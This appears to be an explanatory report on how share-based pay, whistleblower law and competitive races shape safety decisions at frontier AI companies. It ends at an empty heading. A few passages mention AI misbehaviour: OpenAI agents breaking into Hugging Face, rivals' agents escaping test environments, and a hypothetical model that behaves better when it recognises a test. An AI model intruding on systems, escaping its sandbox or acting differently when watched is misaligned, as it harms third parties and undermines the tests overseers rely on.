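# Financial incentives, safety oversight and whistleblower protection at frontier AI companies

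## What a frontier AI company is, and why its insiders matter

A frontier AI company trains artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. Their models write text and software, answer questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Some of these abilities could also help an attacker break into computer systems. The companies largely decide how much testing a model needs and when customers may use it, and the people who make those decisions usually hold shares in the company. An employee who thinks a release is dangerous therefore has a financial reason to keep quiet, and may also have signed a contract that forbids talking about it. Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish such people for speaking up.

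"At or near the highest capability" is a loose test, and legislators have needed a firmer one. California's chose computing power. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the state's frontier AI law covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year have extra duties. The European Union's computing threshold for its safety requirements is ten times lower.

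### Who owns the companies

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. They opened at $111.50, against an offer price of $83, and had fallen to about $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Most earlier holders accepted a lock-up that barred them from selling for up to 180 days after the listing. Staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

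Buyers of these shares get little say in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes three special classes of stock that carry votes but no claim on profits. The seven co-founders hold one class, which has 50.1% of the general vote. A trust holds another and can elect a majority of the board. The third is for non-founder employees and carries votes only on certain matters.

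Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors can cite that purpose to defend an unprofitable decision to shareholders. They also decide how much weight each interest gets, so they may hold back a profitable model for safety's sake or may conclude that releasing it serves humanity.

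OpenAI filed for a flotation in June 2026 and meant to complete it within the year, but by the start of December it had moved the date to the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), a Brazilian magazine's account of reporting by the Financial Times. The business, OpenAI Group, is also a public benefit corporation, and a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. When the company took this form in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and current and former employees and investors the other 47%. Later fundraising has diluted the stakes of the Foundation and Microsoft. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more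 than tenfold over 15 years. The non-profit that is supposed to keep the business to its mission therefore gains financially as the business grows in value.

The other companies are part of larger listed groups. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta builds its models in-house. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so a single model release probably affects their employees' wealth less than it would at Anthropic or OpenAI. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, became a subsidiary of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX listed in June. The AI business is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. xAI started as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, so a company's legal form is not necessarily a lasting safeguard.

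### From training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a useful example of how a frontier model is developed, because the company published several statements about it during its development. Like its rivals, it began with a training run, in which engineers pass enormous quantities of data through thousands of chips while a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers improve. Because nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, the developers have to test for them, and they sometimes find abilities they did not aim for.

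The tests they run depend on the company's safety framework, its published rules on which model capabilities require which tests and safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

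In August 2026 OpenAI believed that Astra might reach that level. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company slowed the release to add safety testing. On 18 August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. A month earlier, OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Constantin put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%, using chips that could otherwise train the next model or serve paying customers.

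On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. The release began two days later. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) with the release, listing what it considered the most important things to know about the safety of the launch.

OpenAI handled these events fairly well, since it delayed a valuable product and told the public why. But OpenAI itself had written the threshold, judged whether the model crossed it, begun to revise the rules while the model was in testing, and chosen what to publish at the end.

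OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's procedure more fully. A model passes through three stages: research, in which engineers keep it inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment); internal deployment, in which staff use it for their own work; and external deployment, in which customers get it. A safety review comes before each move to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group, a body inside the company, "may" review the decision, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI published this after Astra's release, so it does not establish who signed off on Astra. Readers also can't tell from the word "may" which decisions reach the advisory group, though an engineer on the project could probably find out in an afternoon.

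Staff can see much more than outsiders can. While a model is still in research, outsiders often do not know it exists, but the team has the raw test results, including those from tests it later dropped. Once colleagues start using the model for their own work, the staff who run the monitoring know how often the monitoring raised an alarm and how many alarms a person looked into. By the time of release, insiders know whether the testers had enough time, who objected, and whether someone set the launch date before the results came in. Companies need not include any of this in their published safety reports.

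Some outsiders learn more than the public does. California's emergency-services office receives summaries, normally every three months, of the larger developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The EU's code of practice says developers should bring in independent evaluators for new frontier models unless a model is at least as safe as an existing one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code, and Meta has declined to. According to Kodama and Chen, the recommended minimum access for evaluators is 20 business days. Insiders still know more than these outsiders, because the company writes the summaries and supplies the evaluators with the model and the documents.

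A stock-market listing also helps in part. Anthropic had to describe its governance and risks publicly before it could sell shares. But securities rules exist to protect investors, so they cover dangers to other people mainly when those dangers could cost investors money.

### What insiders know and what they stand to lose

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from an advocacy group that supports AI insiders, argues that employees are much better placed than any regulator to detect risks, because the technology moves quickly and few people outside the companies understand it or the culture around it. The group would be expected to take this view, since it campaigns for stronger protection, and the guide does not measure how much better placed employees are. The claim is still hard to dispute for the months before a release, when a regulator may have nothing to examine. It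 is weaker for any single employee. A tester may know that a model failed a test but not that another team has already built a safeguard against the failure. An insider's report is therefore a reason to investigate, but it can be wrong.

But the people with this knowledge are paid by the company that gains from the release, and much of their pay is in shares, options or units whose value follows the company's. This is called equity compensation. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put equity at between 44% and 57% of an Anthropic engineer's total pay.

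Employees come to own granted equity over time, on a schedule called vesting. If an employee receives 400 shares that vest over four years, 100 each year, and leaves after two, they keep 200 and normally lose the rest.

Owning shares can also make an employee more careful, because a disaster would ruin the share price, so equity doesn't necessarily buy silence. But the gain from a successful release tends to come soon and go to shareholders. The harm from a dangerous one may come years later, or never, and may fall on people who have no connection with the company and no way to make it compensate them. An employee who looks only at the share price will give that sort of harm too little weight.

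Contracts add to the pressure. A confidentiality agreement is a contract not to reveal company information, such as one that stops the mechanic from telling a rival firm what his employer pays for spare parts. Frontier AI companies have serious reasons to want such agreements, since a leaked technical detail could help a competitor or a thief. The agreements become a problem when they also cover safety information, such as the condition of the brakes in the mechanic's case.

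A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The mechanic becomes one when he tells the transport inspector that the depot is sending out buses with worn brakes. At an AI company, whistleblowing is harder to distinguish from ordinary work, because safety researchers and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) report dangers to their managers as part of the job. Ganz and Koch warn that an employer can use this to argue that such a person was only doing the job and so deserves no protection. They also count contractors, former employees, board members and the staff of outside testing organisations as insiders, and would protect them too.

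Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, loss of equity or other harm that an employer imposes because of a report. It can be subtle. If the manager moves the mechanic to permanent night shifts a week after the inspector's visit, the mechanic keeps his job and salary, and the manager can say that the rota needed changing. For the many AI staff who work in the United States on a visa, dismissal can also threaten their right to stay.

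### Three kinds of concern

What an insider can safely do about a concern depends heavily on whether it involves a broken law, a broken company promise, or a danger that breaks no rule.

Traditional whistleblower laws are best suited to cases where an employee discovers a clear breach of the law, such as a mechanic who finds that his manager has forged an inspection certificate. Managers at an AI company who hide an accident may commit a similar breach. California requires a frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident to report it to the state's emergency-services office within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. An employee who knows that the company missed the deadline can identify the law it broke and the date the report was due.

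A company can break its own promise without breaking the law. If the legal minimum for brake pads is two millimetres and a bus company promises four, it can legally send out a bus with three. For AI companies, whether breaking a promise is illegal depends on where they made it. A large developer that breaks a promise in its published safety framework also breaks the California law, which requires it to comply with that framework, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, as Kodama and Chen point out.

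Other promises have less legal force. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reproduces the message. An employee who later saw managers rush a model out could cite the pledge against them. But it is not obviously part of a safety framework, and it contains no number to check. A false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can itself breach the California law, but it would be hard to prove that a pledge this general was false.

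A company can also rewrite its framework, as OpenAI set out to do while Astra was in testing. The new version may well be stricter, but it can equally drop the rule that an employee was about to cite.

Some dangers are not covered by any rule. A new model of bus might have doors that jam in hard frost even though it has passed every inspection. If the company's notice does not mention doors, the mechanic can point only to what might happen to the passengers. An AI tester could be in the same position after noticing that a model behaves well whenever it appears to recognise a test and less well otherwise. The model may have passed everything in the framework because the framework consists of tests.

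Many whistleblower laws protect only reports of law-breaking, and Ganz and Koch observe that nobody can report the violation of a law that does not exist. A few US states also protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health and safety. California now protects reports of catastrophic danger from frontier AI, but only by employees whose job is to assess or manage that risk. Concerns about dangers that break no law are likely to be common in a field where the technology changes faster than the rules. They are also the hardest to judge, because an honest manager and an honest tester can disagree about how much danger the same results show, and the evidence that might settle the disagreement is usually inside the company.

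## How pay in company shares raises the cost of dissent

An AI engineer who is fairly sure that a release is dangerous may still decide that reporting it would cost her too much. Like a mechanic who calls the transport inspector, an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic risks her wages, but her shares are often worth far more, and the company has a lot of control over when she gets them and when she can sell them.

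### From grant to cash

Companies mostly grant equity in two forms. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to give the employee a share once they meet certain conditions, usually staying for a set period. An option is a right to buy a share later at the exercise price, which the company sets on the day of the grant. In an example from SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*, a financial guide for staff, the exercise price is $10 and the share is now worth $50, so the holder gains $40 before tax.

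The employee then has to wait for the grant to vest. Many technology companies use a four-year schedule in which nothing vests during the first year, a quarter vests on the first anniversary (the "cliff"), and the rest vests gradually. In SmartAsset's example of a 20,000-share award, someone who leaves after 11 months gets nothing, while someone who leaves after 12 gets 5,000 shares. OpenAI's hiring materials do not describe a standard award, so terms there may vary by employee.

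Even after options vest, the holder has to pay the exercise price to get the shares and may owe tax on the gain straight away. At SmartAsset's prices, an employee with 5,000 options would need $50,000 to buy the shares and could face tax on a gain of $200,000, perhaps without being able to sell any shares to cover the bill. Companies often give departing employees only a limited time to exercise their options, so someone who is suddenly dismissed can lose some of what she has already earned.

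A private company's shares have no public market, and the company can restrict private sales. Forge Global, which arranges trades in private companies' shares, does so only with the company's explicit approval. Staff therefore mostly wait for a tender offer, an organised sale at a set price. In April 2026 Anthropic completed one for about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, for a total of $4.66 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. It was open to selected shareholders, including current and former employees. Wilson (2026) reported in *AI liquidity* that by June, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had together cashed out about $14 billion.

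*OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) shows OpenAI's tender offers growing from $1.5 billion in November 2024 to $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in August 2026. Outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank bought the shares in the first two, but OpenAI used its own money in the third, so employees who sold in August were selling to their employer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave unfinished safety work as his reason for not listing the company in 2026, according to *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*, a report by the Swedish business site Dagens PS. That may be a good reason, but the delay also keeps staff dependent on sales that the company organises.

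After a listing, staff can sell their shares on a public market, but they do not fully control when. Anthropic's employees could sell a tenth of their holdings on the first day and may sell another 35% once the company publishes its annual results early in 2027. After that, most of them will need a trading plan that commits them in advance to the number of shares, the price and the date, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. US rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling, but Anthropic will make many employees wait 60.

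Companies normally impose these plans only on senior managers. A wealth adviser to Anthropic staff told Business Insider that the wider rule should let executives discuss sensitive information more openly with employees. If she is right, more people inside Anthropic will be able to notice a problem, but few of them will be able to sell their shares quickly once they do.

Managers can punish a critic without firing her by giving her a smaller grant at the next pay review or leaving her out of the next tender offer. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, which became public in 2024, departing employees could lose even equity that had already vested.

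### What staff at OpenAI and Anthropic hold

The best figures for Anthropic come from its stock-market filing. At the end of September 2026, holders of its options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Holders would normally lose the other $46 billion or so if they left before it vested. These figures exclude restricted stock units (RSUs). In June, the company still had $23.7 billion of RSU costs to record in its accounts, over an average of about two years.

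The filing does not break these totals down by employee. Dividing $119 billion by the roughly 5,300 staff Anthropic had in September would be misleading, because former employees hold options too and a few people hold a great many. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options in 2024, worth roughly $1 billion at the price range for the listing.

Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that 598 non-founders held at least $100 million in equity. The research firm Sacra estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees could hold vested equity worth $1 million or more. Both firms used models built on public information, and Reuters could not verify either estimate. Hill also profits from investor interest in such shares.

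Staff well outside research also receive equity. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised for an administrative business partner to manage leaders' calendars and expense claims, at a salary of $140,000 to $190,000. The advertisement described equity as "a major component of the total compensation". Options that Anthropic granted that year had an average exercise price of $1.30, so a hypothetical grant of 10,000 would have been worth $817,000 at the listing price of $83, after deducting the exercise price. An employee in this role may know, for example, that executives fixed a launch date before the safety review.

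OpenAI publishes less because it is a private company. Its British subsidiary had 110 employees in 2025 and recorded £87 million in pay and £168 million in share-based compensation, according to Dagens PS, citing the Guardian. That is an average of about £790,000 in pay and £1.5 million in shares per person. The share figure is an accounting cost for the year, not money employees received, and a few highly paid researchers could raise the average in such a small office. Earlier reports put stock compensation across the whole company at about $1.5 million per employee.

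The figures Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic's engineers come from staff who chose to disclose their pay, so they may not be representative. Company accounts have different biases, but both sources suggest that equity makes up about half of pay or more.

Rapid growth makes old share grants worth much more than they seemed to be at hiring. Anthropic's shares rose from $25.91 in the April tender offer to $83 in the November listing, slightly more than tripling in seven months.

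### Weighing the cost of speaking

An employee dismissed after reporting a concern forfeits her unvested equity. The size of this loss depends on how managers react to her report, and a court could in principle make the company repay it. Employees who keep their jobs, and former employees who kept their shares, also lose money if their disclosures lower the share price. This can happen even if no manager retaliates, and laws against retaliation don't cover the loss because it comes from the market.

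A simple rule brings the two losses together. An employee who weighs the matter in money will speak when

q × B > r × (S + V + F) + d × H

Here q is the chance that speaking changes the outcome, and B is the value she places on that change. On the other side, r is the chance of retaliation, S is the salary she would lose, V is the equity she would forfeit, and F is the harm to her later career. In the last term, d is the fall in the share price and H is the number of shares she holds.

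A hypothetical engineer earns $560,000 a year, half of it in shares. When she joined, the company granted her 56,000 shares at $20 each, worth $1.12 million, to vest over four years. After 18 months she reports a danger and the company dismisses her. By then 21,000 of her shares have vested. She loses the other 35,000, which are worth $700,000 at the grant price, or $2.1 million if the price has tripled to $60.

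She would have to guess the other numbers before speaking. Suppose she expects to spend six months out of work (S = $140,000) and to earn $260,000 less over the rest of her career (F). She puts the chance of retaliation at 30%, expects the news to cut the share price by 5%, and thinks she has a 10% chance of changing the outcome.

| | Share price still $20 | Share price now $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity, V | $700,000 | $2,100,000 |
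| Expected cost of retaliation, r × (S + V + F) | $330,000 | $750,000 |
| Loss on shares she already owns, d × H | $21,000 | $63,000 |
| Total cost of speaking | $351,000 | $813,000 |
| Value she must place on the change, B | $3.51 million | $8.13 million |

The danger is the same in both columns, but she now has to care more than twice as much about it before speaking up makes sense for her, purely because the company has done well.

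A colleague who received the same grant and has vested all of it has no unvested equity to lose, so his expected cost of retaliation is only $120,000. But he owns 56,000 shares, so a $3 fall in the share price would cost him $168,000. A law that protected him perfectly from retaliation by his employer would therefore remove less than half of his total cost. Few long-serving employees are in exactly this position, because companies usually add new grants as the old ones vest.

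But V is most of what the engineer stands to lose, so it matters whether a court would restore it. According to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the leading federal proposal on AI whistleblowers does not name equity among its remedies, and case law on unvested equity is unsettled.

The rule treats every dollar alike, but someone with $20 million in the bank can lose another million without much hardship. Tender offers and listings therefore probably make some employees freer to speak, because they turn shares into savings that the company cannot touch. The rule also counts only what the engineer gains from a safer release. If the danger is real, most of the benefit goes to strangers, while she bears nearly all of the loss from speaking up, so even employees who correctly weigh their own interests will speak less often than the public would want.

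The effect of a disclosure on the share price is the hardest term to estimate. Anthropic's shares fell 27% between the first trade on 19 November and the close on 24 November, a period that Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) describes. On 30 November they rose almost 16%, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a report on a German investment site. With swings that large, the effect of most single disclosures would be hard to detect.

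A delay to the release schedule may not be bad news for shareholders. The 30 November rise came as investors were discussing an essay in which Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the initial training of Anthropic's next leading model. The financial site Motley Fool said the essay had not caused the rise, but reported that investors seemed to find the delay reassuring because it eased their worries about regulation. An announcement by the chief executive is much milder news than an accusation by an employee, so d could still be large for a whistleblower.

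### Evidence from other industries

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether companies use equity to keep staff quiet. Its sample contains 784 lawsuits that shareholders brought against 663 US companies between 1996 and 2011 over false financial reports. The paper compares the options these companies granted to ordinary staff with grants at similar companies, and with their own grants in other years.

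Companies granted more options while they were misreporting. Their grants to ordinary staff averaged 2.49% of all shares, against 1.62% at comparison companies, according to the finance magazine CFO. Fortune (2017) reports a 14% increase during the alleged misconduct, which must be based on a different comparison. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations.

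This evidence fits the idea that managers were paying for silence, but it doesn't prove it. Inflated profits make a company look as if it is growing fast, and fast-growing companies tend to grant a lot of options anyway. In a published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees*, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan called the evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects. The sample also includes only companies that ended up in court, so it can't show how many others kept their misreporting secret.

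The effect on the employee carries over best to AI. Someone with valuable options has a reason to keep quiet whether or not a manager meant to give her one, and the sums at AI companies are very large. The share-price effect probably carries over less well. False accounts inflate the share price directly, so exposing them nearly always brings it down, whereas a report about a dangerous model may not. Many AI safety concerns also don't involve a clear breach of the law, as false accounts do.

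Pay in shares may change how staff do their ordinary work as well as what they report. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that when ordinary employees received more of their pay in options, their companies did more to make their profits look better. The companies relied more on real business decisions, such as cutting useful spending to meet a target, than on accounting entries. At an AI company, the equivalent might be a team quietly dropping a slow test. The link was weaker where outsiders monitored the company closely, which is some reason to think independent testing can offset the pressure.

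Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) studied chief executives' stock options and product recalls in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*. In the university's account of the research, also titled *Throwing caution to the wind*, Gilroy (2015) explains that boards often give chief executives options because they assume executives are too cautious, since they could lose their income, reputation and job if a risk goes wrong. Option holders gain when the share price rises and lose comparatively little when it falls, because they don't have to use an option that has become worthless.

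According to the consumer group Public Citizen, the study covered companies with sales and assets of at least $10 million in two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates closely. The researchers compared the share of each chief executive's pay that came in options, averaged over two years, with later recalls. Companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options were more likely to have a recall and had more recalls. The link was weaker for founders and longer-serving chief executives.

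A board that wants fast growth may both offer more options and accept more risk, so the options may not cause the recalls. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a company that recalls its products readily will look worse than one that hides faults. The study applies more to Dario Amodei or Sam Altman than to their engineers, because chief executives decide how much risk to take, while most employees can only object. If the study's finding about founders holds for AI, the link should be weaker at Anthropic, which its founders still run.

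Early employees' options at Anthropic also work differently from those in the study. With an average exercise price of $2.91 and a share price of $83, a 10% fall in the share price cuts the options' value by about 10.4%. Option holders lose almost the same proportion as shareholders, so the options give them little incentive to gamble.

*CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* reports that companies whose chief executives owned more stock were slower to recall faulty medical devices, with longer delays for the most serious faults. Waiting made the share price fall further when the recall came. These executives had a strong financial reason to act early but still tended to delay, perhaps because the cost of a recall was certain and they hoped the fault would never come out.

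None of these studies covers AI companies. The pay figures show how much AI staff could lose, but not that anyone has stayed silent to avoid losing it. A company could check its own records to see whether employees with large unvested holdings use the internal reporting channel less than colleagues in similar jobs. Probably only the company has data on both holdings and reports.

### Why equity may not buy silence

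Some researchers expect shares to encourage reporting. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that people who own stock should want to expose fraud early, because the stock's long-term value depends partly on stopping fraud before it grows. The same could apply to AI safety, since an employee whose shares vest over several years will still own many of them if an accident brings lawsuits and new regulation. On this view, vesting and lock-ups help because they stop people from taking the money and leaving before the consequences arrive.

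The argument is strongest for dangers that would soon hurt customers and could be traced to the company. It is weak for a small chance of an enormous disaster, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. The evidence from financial misconduct also counts against it. The same paper cites the finding by Call and colleagues and a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman, which found that unrestricted stock (stock that holders are free to sell) also made people less willing to report misconduct.

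Some people speak out anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement even though he expected to lose his vested equity. Cases like his show that B can outweigh the loss of that equity. They are a poor guide to how common such people are, because employees who made the same calculation and kept quiet rarely say so.

Anthropic's seven founders have also each pledged 80% of their personal equity in the company to philanthropy. The company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding, according to International Business Times UK. Dario Amodei held about 245 million shares at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They were worth about $20 billion at the listing price, so he would keep about $4 billion if he fulfils his pledge. Each founder also sold about $280 million of shares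 in the listing, so all of them could live comfortably even if the share price fell.

The pledge makes greed a less convincing explanation for the founders' decisions. But it removes less than 80% of the financial pressure, because a founder who wants to fund good causes can fund more of them when the share price is high. Someone who believes the money will save lives might find it easier to justify a risky release than someone who wants it for themselves. The pledge also covers only seven people, and the other 5,300 or so employees still have to make the engineer's calculation about their own savings.

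## How competition and investors press on release decisions

A chief executive who owns no shares might still release a model before testing is finished because a rival is about to release one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure, in which teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still end up running a high risk of one.

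### A race in which safety costs speed

Several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each has a capability, x, representing its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, x − s, wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.

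Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. When µ is large, capability usually decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners, but when µ is small, cutting corners can easily win it.

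Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. But it had a 1-in-n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

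s = µ / (e × n)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e × n). If µ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety.

If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected value to about 0.54. The other team then has a reason to cut too. They stop when both reach s = 0.5, because a team that cut further to 0.4 would lower its expected value from 0.25 to 0.24. Each team's expected value is then half what it was when both chose complete safety, and the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

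Real companies know something about their own strength and often about their rivals'. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks, because they have little chance of winning otherwise. As long as µ is no more than en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is

1 − nµ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins, and its level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by e (again up to 1). A team that is far ahead can afford to be careful, while a team that is only just ahead has to rush. The chance of disaster is

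1 − µ / (e(n + 1))

when µ is less than e. For larger µ, the formula has an extra term, + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ).

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

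In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race to build AI is safer when skill matters more and when the teams dislike each other less. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities also makes it more dangerous, which suggests that public league tables of AI models may do some harm. This finding is not an argument against whistleblowing, because an employee who reveals that her company skipped a test discloses its level of safety, not its capability.

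### How well the model fits the industry

Nobody can measure e or µ, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts. It is more useful to ask whether AI companies are in the kind of situation the model describes.

The model has a single prize, but companies release new AI models every few months and sell them side by side, so a company that falls behind in the spring can catch up by the autumn. This ought to weaken the pressure, unless companies expect one release to settle the race, as some may. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's listing document, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core plan is to have its AI improve itself, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

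Safety work does not always slow a company down. In *ai arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the LessWrong forum, one reader argued that teams need some safety to be effective in the real world. An AI agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. This argument applies well to faults that customers notice, but gives companies little reason to run a test that would take another month and probably find nothing.

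Hostility between the companies is hard to judge. The Tech Portal reported that Amazon and Google each held Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the listing price. Google therefore makes money even when its own AI lab loses to Anthropic. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were worried about safety, and people with that history may care a great deal about who wins.

The model is too optimistic in at least one respect, because its teams treat a disaster as a total loss, whereas shareholders' losses are capped. It also leaves out regulators, minor accidents that might serve as warnings, and promises.

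### Less time for tests

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, is the best-known case of a launch date limiting the time for safety tests. Two months later the Washington Post, citing interviews with unnamed people, reported that OpenAI had pressed staff to finish testing for catastrophic risks in a single week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

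In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that short testing periods were becoming normal at OpenAI. Testers had spent about six months with GPT-4 before its 2023 release, but they now had days with newer models, and some had less than a week with its o3 model. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

Both reports rely on people who may have had grievances, and shorter testing is not always worse, since automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But these tests mostly look for abilities that somebody has already thought of, so they are a poor substitute for slow exploration. The Financial Times also quoted a GPT-4 tester who said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

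Neither report establishes that rivals caused the rush. A company with no competitors might also hurry, to please investors or because its engineers were excited. But the timing of the GPT-4o launch suggests that OpenAI had Google in mind.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' written rules also address competition. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

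The argument for such a clause is sensible, but it applies only to misuse. If a rival sells a model that will help anyone write a computer virus and OpenAI's model refuses to, criminals will use the rival's, and OpenAI will lose customers without preventing many attacks. OpenAI's agents, however, are just as dangerous when a rival's agents are breaking out of their test environments. The clause also leaves OpenAI to judge its rival's safeguards, which it can see only from outside, when it would profit from finding them weak.

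In its 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. It dropped this promise in the February 2026 version. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical commentary, describes the replacement as a set of goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Likewise, in the race model, a leader that knows its rivals' strength is only as careful as its lead allows.

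Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The two-team example partly supports him. If one team switches to complete safety while the other stays at a safety level of 0.5, the careful team wins only 12.5% of the time, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 44%.

But that calculation assumes the other team does not react. If the careful team makes a promise that its rival believes, the rival has less need to rush, and under the same assumptions its best choice rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. The chance of disaster then falls to about 12%. Even the careful team does better than in the race, with an expected value of 0.33 instead of 0.25. A believable promise can therefore be worth making alone, at least with one rival. With four or five rivals, each would still worry about the others,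 so the benefit would be smaller.

Anthropic's promise was probably never very credible, because the company could rewrite it, and did. Tech Trenches notes that the company was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it, though it does not claim a causal link.

### What Anthropic told its investors

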